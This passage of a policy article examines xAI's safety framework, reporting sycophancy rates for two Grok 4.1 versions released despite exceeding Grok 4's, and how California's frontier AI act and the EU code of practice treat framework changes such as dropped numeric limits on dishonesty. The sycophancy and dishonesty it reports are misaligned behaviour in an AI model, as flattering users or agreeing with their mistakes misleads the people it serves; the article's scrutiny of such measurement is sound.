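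xAI knew about this episode and cited it in its framework as a reason to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. It set no limit, however. In November 2025, xAI reported sycophancy rates of 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, compared with 7% for Grok 4, and released both. Measuring a fault gives users little protection if no result can stop the release.

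### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the act doesn't prescribe any numbers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

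The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to give each update to their framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. They send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The code also asks them to define measurable tiers of risk. They may publish a summary that leaves out sensitive details instead of the full framework.

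xAI comes under both sets of rules. It signed the safety and security chapter in 2025, and xAI stated in December that its framework complied with the California act. Removing two numbers that were supposed to decide releases looks like a material change, so a justification would have been due by the end of July 2026. The June framework doesn't contain one, and its public text has no changelog. xAI could meet the California duty in a separate document, and it could define its tiers in the version it gives the AI Office.

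Neither set of rules requires a company to get approval before it loosens a limit. A medical device manufacturer in the United States has to wait for the FDA to authorise new acceptance criteria, whereas an AI developer in California can change its framework first and has to explain the change only afterwards, without needing anyone to accept the explanation.

The California act may also discourage precise limits. Because developers must follow their published frameworks, a company that promises a dishonesty rate below 50% risks a penalty whenever a model exceeds it. Violations are much harder to show if the company promises only an overall judgment. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the act took effect and dropped its numeric limits six months after it took effect. Its documents don't show that the law was the reason. A legislature that wants companies to keep numeric limits would have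 to require them.
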